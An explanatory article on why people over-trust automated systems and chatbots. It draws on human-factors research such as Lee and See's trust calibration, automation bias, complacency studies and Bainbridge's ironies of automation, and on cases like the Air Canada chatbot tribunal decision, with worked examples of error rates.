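# Misplaced trust in automation that seems too good to be true, and how it distorts judgements of cost and benefit

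## What does it mean to trust an automated system too much?

Automation is technology that selects data, makes decisions or carries out actions that a person would otherwise perform. Examples include autopilots, spell-checkers, programs that score benefit claims, and chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language. Many are decision aids, which give a person a warning, a recommendation or an answer but leave the decision to them. Over-trusting a system means expecting it to do more than it can. Researchers began studying over-trust mainly because of aviation accidents in which crews had left a faulty system in charge. The subject is now relevant to anyone who asks a chatbot about a visa or a refund.

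Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved travellers. According to the website's chatbot, a traveller who had already flown could still apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, applied for the refund within a week of the first purchase, and did not get it. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

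Over-reliance means acting on a system's output when the output is wrong or the system does not suit the task. A person can over-rely on a system without being to blame for it. Moffatt over-relied on the chatbot, but the tribunal found the reliance reasonable because a customer has no reason to know that one part of an airline's website is accurate and another is not. Moffatt had also telephoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the agent mentioned the rule on late applications.

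### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. This is one of the most cited definitions in the field. Someone who has already worked out a sum, for example, has no need to trust a calculator with it, because the answer is no longer uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output.

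Lee and See treat trust as part of a sequence, taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, that leads from belief to action. A person's beliefs about a system (it was right last time, a friend recommends it) shape their attitude towards it, the attitude shapes their intention to use it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this, as when an operator trusts a system but lacks the time to switch it on, or finds that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews other cases in which people say they trust an AI system but then don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the stakes look high.

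People can also rely on automation without trusting it. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their own judgements about equally after advice from either. Outside the laboratory, people often rely on a system simply because they have no choice. For example, a claimant who must use an agency's online system relies on it whatever they think of it.

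Some philosophers argue that people can't trust a machine, only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. They hold that trust between people rests on good will or a sense of obligation, and a machine has neither. Everett and colleagues allow that this may be right, but reply that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". Whether or not this attitude makes philosophical sense, it affects whether people check what a system does.

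Trust and reliance can differ, so a survey can measure one and miss the other. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports figures from the price-comparison company Uswitch showing that 18% of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion, which is a measure of reliance. Among people who had asked a chatbot for personal advice, 48% trusted it at least as much as a friend or relative, which is a measure of trust. Neither figure shows over-trust, because neither records how good the advice was. The finding that 23% of AI users blamed wrong advice for a real problem is closer to a measure of over-trust, though no survey can count the errors that users never noticed.

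### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can be very high and still be right. It is excessive only in relation to what the system can do, and Lee and See describe the match between the two with three measures. To put numbers on them, suppose that a person's trust is the number of correct answers they expect from a system in every hundred, and that the system's reliability is the number it gets right. (Lee and See's notion of capability is wider than this, and the figures that follow are invented.)

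Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. If a translation app is right 70% of the time, a traveller who expects 95% over-trusts it by 25 percentage points, and one who expects 50% under-trusts it by 20.

Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If one system is 70% reliable and another is 95% reliable, a person who expects 90% from both has no resolution, because the 25-point difference doesn't affect their trust. Good calibration on average can hide this, because a person who expects 82.5% from each system is right about the average but off by 12.5 points on each. Poor resolution does harm when time is short. Suppose each system gives 100 answers, with 30 errors from the weaker system and 5 from the stronger, and the person can check only 100 of the 200. A person who can tell the systems apart checks everything from the weaker one and leaves 5 errors,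 while one who can't and splits the checks evenly leaves 17 or 18.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular time. An airline's chatbot might answer 98 of 100 questions correctly about baggage but only 60 of 100 about refunds. If customers ask about both equally often, its overall score is 79. A customer who expects 79 on either topic is right about the chatbot overall but expects 19 too many correct answers per 100 about refunds. Lee and See would call this low functional specificity. Temporal specificity concerns changes over time. A tax assistant might be 95% reliable for eleven months and 60% reliable in the month after the rules change. Its average for the year is about 92%, so a user who goes by the average over-trusts it by about 32 points in the month when checking would be most useful.

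Trusting automation too much doesn't appear to come from having a trusting temperament. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the system's reliability stayed constant. Unexpectedly, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the system's failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See conjecture that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this idea needs more work.

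### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into four categories that later writers have kept. One is use, which means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Another is misuse, which means relying on automation too much and leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

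Disuse is under-reliance, or neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers forget how rare the event they want to detect is. If an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 5% of normal hours, and a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, then ten thousand hours bring 10 true alarms and about 500 false ones, and operators soon start ignoring the alarm.

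Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a task without due regard for the consequences for the people who must work with the system. Say a manager gives one clerk 400 computer recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day. The clerk has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them, whether or not they trust the computer. An auditor who looked only at the clerk would see misuse, but the manager's decision caused it. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

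Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, that misuse and disuse are both common. The chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats each as the result of a bad choice between an automated and a manual way of doing something. Sometimes people do not recognise that they have both options, and sometimes they misjudge what one of them is worth to them. On this view, a person who relies too much on a system has often misjudged the costs and benefits or never compared them.

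### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue to make a decision instead of looking for and weighing other information. Complacency is monitoring a system less than its error rate warrants. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that researchers had mostly treated the two separately. According to the review, people grow complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

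Both can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. Moffatt made one, since the contradicting page was a click away. Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, made another when he relied on ChatGPT's wrong advice that he needed no visa for Chile, and he missed a conference as a result (OECD, *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport*, 2025).

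An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Don't trust ChatGPT* (Kuner, 2025) describes a Spanish couple who asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa for Puerto Rico. ChatGPT correctly said no but did not mention that they needed an online travel authorisation, the ESTA, and they were stranded at the airport. A second source would have exposed the false answer about Chile at once, but the couple had no false statement to check. They would have had to ask a different question, such as what documents a Spanish citizen needs to board the plane.

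The Spanish traveller said afterwards, "I don't trust that anymore." That reaction is natural, but it may be a second miscalibration. One bad answer out of an unknown number is little evidence of how often the system is wrong, and a person who stops using it altogether may then rely on it too little.

### When reliance is inadvisable

Most reliance on automation is harmless, and much of it is wise. But a person should not act on a system's output without an independent check if any of four conditions holds.

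One way to trust an automated system too much is to rely on it for a kind of case nobody has tested it on. This is easy to overlook when trust has low functional specificity, meaning that people trust the system as a whole instead of judging each function separately. A good record on familiar questions then makes them more likely to trust its answer to an unfamiliar one. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old who took sodium bromide for three months and arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pointed to its service terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

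Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how harmful an error would be, as well as how likely it is. If a restaurant tip is wrong one time in ten and a bad dinner costs $20, the expected loss per tip is $2. If an answer about immigration rules is wrong one time in a hundred and the mistake costs $5,000, the expected loss is $50, so the immigration answer deserves more checking even though it is more reliable. Smartraveller, the Australian government's travel advice service, singles out visas and local laws as the details to double-check. An answer may also deserve checking when the expected loss is small but an error would be irreversible, because the person harmed could not recover.

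Relying on a system is also unwise when nobody can detect its errors. A traveller who gets a wrong answer about visas finds out at the check-in desk. The man who took bromide went three months without a clear warning, and an applicant wrongly rejected by a screening program may never find out.

The last condition is that the person affected cannot contest the result. Moffatt could write to the company and go to a tribunal that charged $125, but would have had little to argue from without a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Even with the screenshot, Moffatt did not obtain an order until February 2024. It was for $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

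A fair objection is that checking takes time, and if people must check everything, automation saves them nothing. The Civil Resolution Tribunal made a related point when it noted that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. The organisation that provides a system can usually test it with far less effort than thousands of users checking it individually. Sometimes the realistic alternative to an unchecked answer is no answer. The four conditions identify when a check is worth the effort, but not who should be responsible for it.

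### User, person decided about, voter

A cost-benefit assessment is a judgement of whether a system's benefits outweigh its costs, including costs that come late or fall on other people. Citizens encounter automation in three roles, and they need different information to make this assessment in each.

A user who chooses a system and receives its output needs to know how much time or money it saves compared with the next best method, how often it is wrong on their kind of question, and how much harm those errors do, including harm that surfaces months later. Only the savings are visible without effort. In Uswitch figures reported by Advanced Television, the attractions of a chatbot over a qualified professional were speed (43%) and price (41%), both of which a user notices immediately. Users have to check some answers to learn the error rate, but those who rely on the system by default, which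 is called passive acceptance, have no occasion to check.

A person subject to a system's decision is in a worse position. Someone else chose the system and may keep the savings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that automation bias has harmed bystanders as well as users, with results ranging from false legal accusations to death. To make an assessment, the person needs to know that a system took part in the decision at all, what information it used, how often it errs in cases like theirs, and how much time and money an appeal would take. An average error rate for the whole population is of limited use to someone in unusual circumstances.

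As a voter, the same citizen pays for public systems and has to weigh everyone's costs together. Suppose an agency automates 100,000 decisions a year and saves $5 on each, or $500,000 in total. The system is right 99% of the time, so it makes 1,000 wrong decisions, each costing the person affected $1,500. Whether the system is worth having depends on how often the clerks it replaced were wrong. If they erred in 2% of cases, the system prevents 1,000 errors, and society gains $1.5 million on top of the saving. If they erred in 0.5% of cases, the system adds 500 errors, which cost $750,000 and leave the public $250,000 worse off overall. The agency's budget shows the same $500,000 saving in both cases. A voter cannot tell which case applies without the clerks' error rate, which the agency may never have measured.

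## Why does apparent competence matter so much to trust?

Few people know how often the systems they use are wrong, so they judge a system by how competent it seems. This perceived competence can differ greatly from measured reliability, yet it strongly influences whether people trust the system. The explanation begins with research on trust between people, which automation researchers later adapted to machines.

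### What trust rests on

In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber analysed trust as a set of expectations. One is that people will perform their roles with technical competence, as a patient expects of a surgeon. Another is fiduciary responsibility, the expectation that someone with a duty of care will put the other person's interests above their own. A skilled surgeon who recommends needless operations for the fee fails in this responsibility. A third is persistence, the expectation that things will go on working as they have. Bonnie Muir extended this approach to machines in 1987.

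Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition of trust is the most widely used according to Lee and See, traced trust to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the skill that lets someone get results in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Lee and See translated these into terms that fit automation. Performance is what a system does and how reliably, process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, and purpose is why its designers built it. The table compares the three accounts, using a tax program as the example.

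| Barber | Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Lee and See | What a user of a tax program would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Ability | Performance | Does it work out the right amount? |
| Persistence | Integrity | Process | Does it apply rules that fit my case? |
| Fiduciary responsibility | Benevolence | Purpose | Did its makers build it to help people like me? |

Competence is only one basis of trust, but it matters especially with machines. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own, only those its designers build into it. Users rarely meet the designers, and few could judge the algorithms, but they all see the output. People also infer one basis of trust from another. They take good performance as a sign of a sound mechanism, and a sound mechanism as a sign of well-meaning designers. Someone impressed by a tax program's first few answers may come to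 believe, without evidence of either, that it applies the right rules and that its makers mean well. According to research on people that Lee and See cite, trust that rests on a single basis can also be volatile.

People sometimes trust a system before they have seen it perform. Trust between people often starts with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith, and Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the same order. Muir and Moray found the reverse in 1996, with faith important early on and predictability last. Their operators had read a description of the automation's purpose and started with a high level of faith in it.

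### Three routes to trust

Lee and See distinguish three ways people turn information into trust. When people reason analytically, they estimate how likely a system is to succeed and what they stand to gain or lose. A traveller who has checked 50 of an app's translations and found 45 correct is reasoning this way. This takes records and effort, and Lee and See doubt that trust usually develops this way, since even experts seldom compare their options exhaustively.

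On the analogical route, a person places the system in a category and trusts it as much as they trust that category. People trust an engineer they have never met because they trust the training and regulation behind the title. Reputation and gossip work in a similar way. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect.

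In the affective route, trust comes from feelings, such as ease when a system behaves as expected or alarm when it does not. Lee and See hold that feelings influence analysis more than analysis influences feelings, and that existing trust affects which information people select and how they interpret it. A user who likes a system may therefore count its successes and excuse its errors. People who cannot test a system have little to analyse, so they must rely on analogy and feeling.

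### From cue to judgement

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents a model adapted from research on how people judge personality. People cannot directly observe a system's actual trustworthiness, so they infer it from cues, much as they might infer from a colourful wardrobe that someone is an extravert. For the judgement to be accurate, a cue must be available and relevant, meaning that it varies with the quality being judged. The person must then notice the cue and give it the right weight.

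The process can fail at any of these points. A brand's popularity is easy to see but only weakly relevant. The quality of a system's training data may be highly relevant, but users often have no access to that information or overlook the link to it. Even people who find good evidence can misjudge its weight. Schlicker and colleagues report that lay people tend to be swayed more by a few experiences of their own than by large-scale test results.

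Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit. The chatbot answers in two seconds, in clear and confident legal prose. In the tenant's experience, people who answer quickly and articulately often know the subject, so the tenant concludes that the chatbot does too. If that conclusion is wrong, the tenant won't find out without checking the answer.

Some invented figures show how inferring accuracy from fluency can go wrong. Human advisers give 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. They sound fluent in 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 560 right answers and 90 wrong ones. A fluent answer from a human adviser is therefore right 86% of the time, which makes fluency a useful guide. A chatbot is also right 700 times in 1,000, but it sounds fluent every time, so its fluent answers are right only 70% of the time and fluency doesn't help to tell them from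 the wrong ones. A tenant who applies the human figure to the chatbot overestimates its accuracy by 16 percentage points.

According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer and more elaborate explanations raised people's confidence in AI answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers may also think they understand a subject because they have read a fluent explanation of it, which gives them another reason not to check. Difficulty normally prompts people to monitor their own thinking, and *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links instant, fluent answers to a loss of this prompt, especially among novices. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) also lists an appearance of objectivity among the reasons people approve AI output without verifying it, though it synthesises other research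 and does not test this itself.

Other people's opinions are cues as well. Schlicker and colleagues describe how one person's judgement of a system becomes evidence for the next person, who may pass it on. If nobody in the chain has checked the system, its popularity shows only that people accept it. Even a judgement that is accurate for one person may be wrong for another. In their example, a system classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A light-skinned user who wants at least 90% accuracy can rightly be satisfied, but would mislead a dark-skinned friend who has the same standard by recommending the system.

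The halo effect occurs when a good impression in one respect raises a person's opinion in others. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, warn that people who see a system process data well may assume it is equally good at complex decisions or ethical judgements. They take this warning from earlier writers and did not test it. The warning fits the point that ability is specific to a domain, and the halo effect is one way trust comes to have low functional specificity.

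### Do human-like descriptions make people trust a system more?

Critics of AI marketing often argue that words such as "intelligent" and "decides" make systems seem more capable than they are. Inie and colleagues tested the effect of such language on 954 people recruited online. They invented eight pairs of products, including a restaurant recommender and an investment adviser, and a driverless truck and a driverless bus. For each product they wrote two pitches of fewer than 80 words, one with human-like terms and one without. The human-like pitch described the product as something that thinks, acts with some independence, has a biological structure or communicates.

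Participants saw pairs of products, with one product in each pair, picked at random, described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording. They then answered one of two questions or, in the first of the two studies, both: which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, and which they thought would give its users better output. They chose the product with human-like wording in 2,544 of 4,985 cases when asked about their own use, and in 2,529 of 4,968 when asked about output. Both shares are about 51% and neither differs significantly from an even split, so there is little sign that human-like wording generally attracted trust.

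The result varied by product. Across the two studies, participants preferred human-like wording for the recommenders and personal assistants when thinking about using them themselves. They preferred plain wording for military drones in the first study but not in the second. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human-like descriptions, while computer knowledge made no significant difference. Some of these exceptions may be due to chance, because Inie and colleagues compared many products and groups, and about one in twenty comparisons will look significant even where no effect exists.

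The experiment is good evidence against the claim that a few human-like words in a product description reliably win trust. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, since nobody used the products or could check their output. Participants also had to choose one product from each pair, and many said they had picked the lesser of two evils. Inie and colleagues did not study systems that talk or look like people. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which human-like design did increase trust, and point out that a designer can give any system such features, whatever it can do.

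The participants' comments show how readily people infer competence from a short text. One participant thought that an imaginary, untested app for skin conditions would make fewer errors because it compared photographs.

### Are people who know less about AI keener to use it?

If ignorance makes systems seem more competent, people who know little about AI should be the most willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups, and 64% to 74% of each predicted that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurer would have aimed AI products at people who knew more about AI.

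Tully and colleagues then compared people's AI literacy (their objective knowledge about AI) with their receptivity (their inclination to use it). In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question AI literacy test and rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Receptivity was 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer, or about half a point for every ten. People with lower AI literacy were also more receptive in a representative US sample of 1,006, and people in countries with less AI expertise were more open to AI.

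In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy were more interested in using AI even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more, so perceived competence does not explain their interest. Tully and colleagues attribute the interest to a sense of magic and awe, which is closer to Lee and See's affective route than to an estimate of ability. In their final study, people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, but less receptive for other tasks. This supports the explanation, since a machine that does calculations seems less magical than one that appears to have a sense of humour.

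*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) suggests that the finding is narrower than the original paper's title implies. It reanalyses a study in which 401 people reported how often they used five kinds of AI tool. Tully and colleagues had averaged the five answers, but the reanalysis separates writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. As literacy rose from two standard deviations below average to two above, the predicted chance of never having used one of these other tools rose from 50% to 82%. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%, and the link was not statistically significant. The link became significant after adjustment for the same personal characteristics as in the original analysis, so the effect for writing assistants is uncertain but not necessarily zero. The clearest pattern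 is that less literate people were more likely to have tried the less common tools, which does not mean they used them heavily.

Other research is mixed, partly because "literacy" covers several kinds of knowledge. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), some studies find that people with better computer skills see algorithms as fairer, while others find that such people see more risk because they know more about how systems use personal data. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood AI ethics better found AI less acceptable for personal uses.

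None of these studies shows that less informed people over-trust AI, because none compares their trust with how well a system performed. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the concern that selling AI as magic may lead customers to overestimate it. This is possible, but the people in these studies who were most inclined to see AI as magical rated it as less capable. They may still be more at risk, because awe motivates people to use a system without helping them spot its mistakes.

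### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

Researchers disagree about what people assume before they have any experience of a system. Some think people know that humans make mistakes but expect machines to work perfectly. This mental template is called the perfect automation schema. It would lead people to trust a machine more than a person at first, then lose more trust when it errs. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* gives the example of early ChatGPT users who trusted its output at once and learned only later that it invented references.

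Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, developed a questionnaire to measure how strongly a person holds this schema. It covers high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. In two studies, participants completed the questionnaire, used imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. The two attitudes were only weakly related. All-or-none thinkers lost more trust after the aid made errors, but people with high expectations did not.

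High expectations of a system can survive an error that would lead an all-or-none thinker to judge it useless. Someone might expect a system to be right 98 times in 100, and hold this view as firmly as if they had seen 100 answers. If they then see nine right answers and one wrong one, their estimate falls only to 107 out of 110, or about 97%. An all-or-none thinker would take the same error as proof that the system is not perfect, and would conclude that it is useless because they recognise no middle ground.

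Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) note in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* that the questionnaire had poor internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions about the same attitude did not agree well. Noisy measurement makes any two attitudes look less related than they are, so the real connection may be somewhat stronger.

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, found nearly the opposite of the perfect automation schema. In three online experiments, participants each made ten decisions about loans, simulated X-rays or chemical containers. The researchers told each participant that their adviser was an experienced human colleague, an AI or a conventional program with fixed rules, and that it was more than 90% reliable. All three groups received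 the same advice. For half the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong. Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 and, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they would want only such an adviser to judge their own case.

| Task | Trust: human expert | Trust: AI | Trust: conventional program | Willing to be judged: human expert | Willing to be judged: AI | Willing to be judged: conventional program |
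|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 85 | 76 | 78 | 2.79 | 3.68 | 3.93 |
| X-rays | 83 | 66 | 70 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.10 |
| Chemical containers | 79 | 67 | 67 | 2.35 | 3.30 | 3.03 |

In every task, people trusted the human expert most, and they were no more forgiving of the human's mistake than of a machine's. Rieger and colleagues called this an imperfect automation schema. Participants also underestimated their advisers, putting average reliability at between 75% and 85% when it was 90% or 100%.

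Two details limit what the experiments can show about over-trust. The researchers excluded 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell whether these people were inattentive or over-trusting. This group made up about one in six of those who received the bad advice, and some of them may have been the most trusting participants. In the loan task, people said they trusted the human more than the machines, but they departed from the human's advice about as much as from the machines'.

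Much of the disagreement may arise because studies compared automation with different kinds of human adviser. Earlier studies that supported the perfect automation schema had not presented the human adviser as an expert. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) varied the human's expertise in another simulated X-ray task and found that people trusted a human expert most, then an AI, then a human novice. Expertise may also help explain a result in *Putting a human in the loop*, where participants who had to hand over a decision chose an algorithm over another person in 66% of cases, although they knew that both were equally accurate.

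The studies also gave people different amounts of information. The perfect automation schema concerns what people assume when they know nothing about a system, but Rieger, Roesler and Manzey gave their participants a reliability figure and three examples of correct decisions. People who have just read that a system is "more than 90%" reliable have little reason to assume it is perfect. Someone who opens a new chatbot without having seen such a figure is closer to the situation the schema describes.

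The finding about all-or-none thinkers is compatible with equal forgiveness on average. Huber and colleagues measured differences between people, while Rieger's experiments compared average reactions to different advisers. A minority could abandon a machine after one error even if the average person treats machines and humans alike. Researchers could test this by giving participants the questionnaire before assigning them a human or machine adviser. They would need to record how often participants checked the advice as well as how much they said they trusted it.

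People may take a human presence as a sign of competence. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) analysed almost 3,000 written answers from more than 450 people and identified "human favoritism" as one of four lines of reasoning about trust. In the related experiment by Inie and colleagues, some participants preferred a product because they assumed a person controlled it, even though the description mentioned no one. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023), a study of hiring and bonus decisions, found that people trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones, but trusted a human and machine together about as much as a human alone. An organisation could exploit this by adding a human reviewer who approves every automated decision.

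People's preferences also depend on their role. In Rieger, Roesler and Manzey's experiments, participants who trusted the human expert most as an adviser were more willing to be judged by at least one of the machines than by that expert. The researchers suggest that people value expertise in an adviser but want consistency and freedom from personal bias in a judge. The machines were only the less objectionable option, since every average in the table's last three columns is below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

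## Why is a system that is nearly always right hard to judge?

People who trust a system because it seems competent can correct that impression by watching how it performs, provided it makes mistakes often. A system that errs once in a thousand cases gives them very few mistakes to learn from, and its long run of correct results makes them less likely to be looking when an error comes.

### Bainbridge's ironies

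*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what is left for people to do when a computer takes over most of the work of running an industrial plant or aircraft. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including checking that the automation works. The company installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, but still relies on the operator to notice when the system goes wrong.

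Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without paying attention to them.

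Operators may also lack the knowledge to check the system's output. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the operator can't follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the computer is used because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no better standard for judging the result. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule they have never heard of is in much the same position, since any plausible answer will look acceptable.

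Automatic control can even hide a fault. Suppose a tank leaks slowly and the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each hour to compensate. The water level stays normal until the valve is fully open, then drops. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

When operators do notice a fault, they may be out of practice, and they need more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. They also need time to work out what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Systems that rarely need human intervention may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

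### What happens in the laboratory

Bainbridge argued mainly from industrial experience. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss an automated system's failures. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

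For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant rate were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed than those with the changing rate. When monitoring was their only task, participants were very good at it, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

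Some of the people with a constant routine had one that was consistently poor, so consistent performance may lull people even when it is bad. The result for people who only had to monitor suggests that people can catch failures but stop looking when other work needs their attention. That result doesn't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because no session lasted longer than half an hour.

Laboratory sessions are short, so experimenters often use systems that fail far more often than real ones. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure during three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired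 monitoring, which also got worse as people gained experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding.

As reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring declined. Bailey's earlier dissertation on what appears to be the same research, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored worse overall. In a 1993 questionnaire experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, by contrast, people with a trusting attitude caught more failures. The results may differ because that questionnaire asked about automation in general, and trust in a particular system that has just worked well for an hour may affect people differently. Neither finding proves that trust caused the difference in monitoring.

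A missed failure is also weak evidence of complacency. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and a pilot checks the gauge once a minute. The pilot will miss five out of six faults. If faults are extremely rare and flying needs constant attention, once a minute may still be the right frequency. Researchers can call the pilot complacent only if they first work out how often a sensible person would look.

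### How many correct answers are enough?

Even a user who checks every answer is slow to learn how often a system errs when it is nearly always right. Suppose a system errs on each question with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of answering *n* questions without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of 100 correct answers in a row is 37% for a system that is wrong 1% of the time, and about 5% for one that is wrong 3% of the time. After 100 correct answers, a user therefore has good reason to doubt an error rate above 3%, but not one of 1%.

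The general rule comes from finding the error rate *p* at which a perfect record over *n* cases would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

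| Answers in a row without an error | Error rates this rules out | Time needed at five questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 20 days |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | About 7 months |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | About 20 months |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | About 16 years |

To show that a system is at least 99.9% reliable, a user needs about 3,000 correct answers and no wrong ones. A system that is exactly 99.9% reliable has only a 5% chance of answering that many correctly in a row. One that is 99.99% reliable would still make at least one error about a quarter of the time. If the system makes a single error, the user needs about 4,700 answers in total.

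These figures hold only if the user would notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials, where "no serious adverse effects were seen" means little unless someone looked for them thoroughly. If a user would notice only one error in four, 100 answers with no apparent mistake rule out only error rates above 12%. A user who never checks may notice no errors at all, and then a perfect record gives no information about the error rate.

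The calculation also assumes that future questions will resemble past ones. If someone asks an airline's chatbot 90 questions about baggage and 10 about refunds, and every answer is correct, only 10 of those answers show how well it handles refunds. Those 10 rule out only refund error rates above about 26%. A record built up with one version of the system also may not apply to the next.

Users could learn much faster by pooling their experience. A thousand people with 100 answers each have 100,000 in total, which is plenty if somebody collects and checks them. But even large test results can be easy to misread.

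### Right once, right every time

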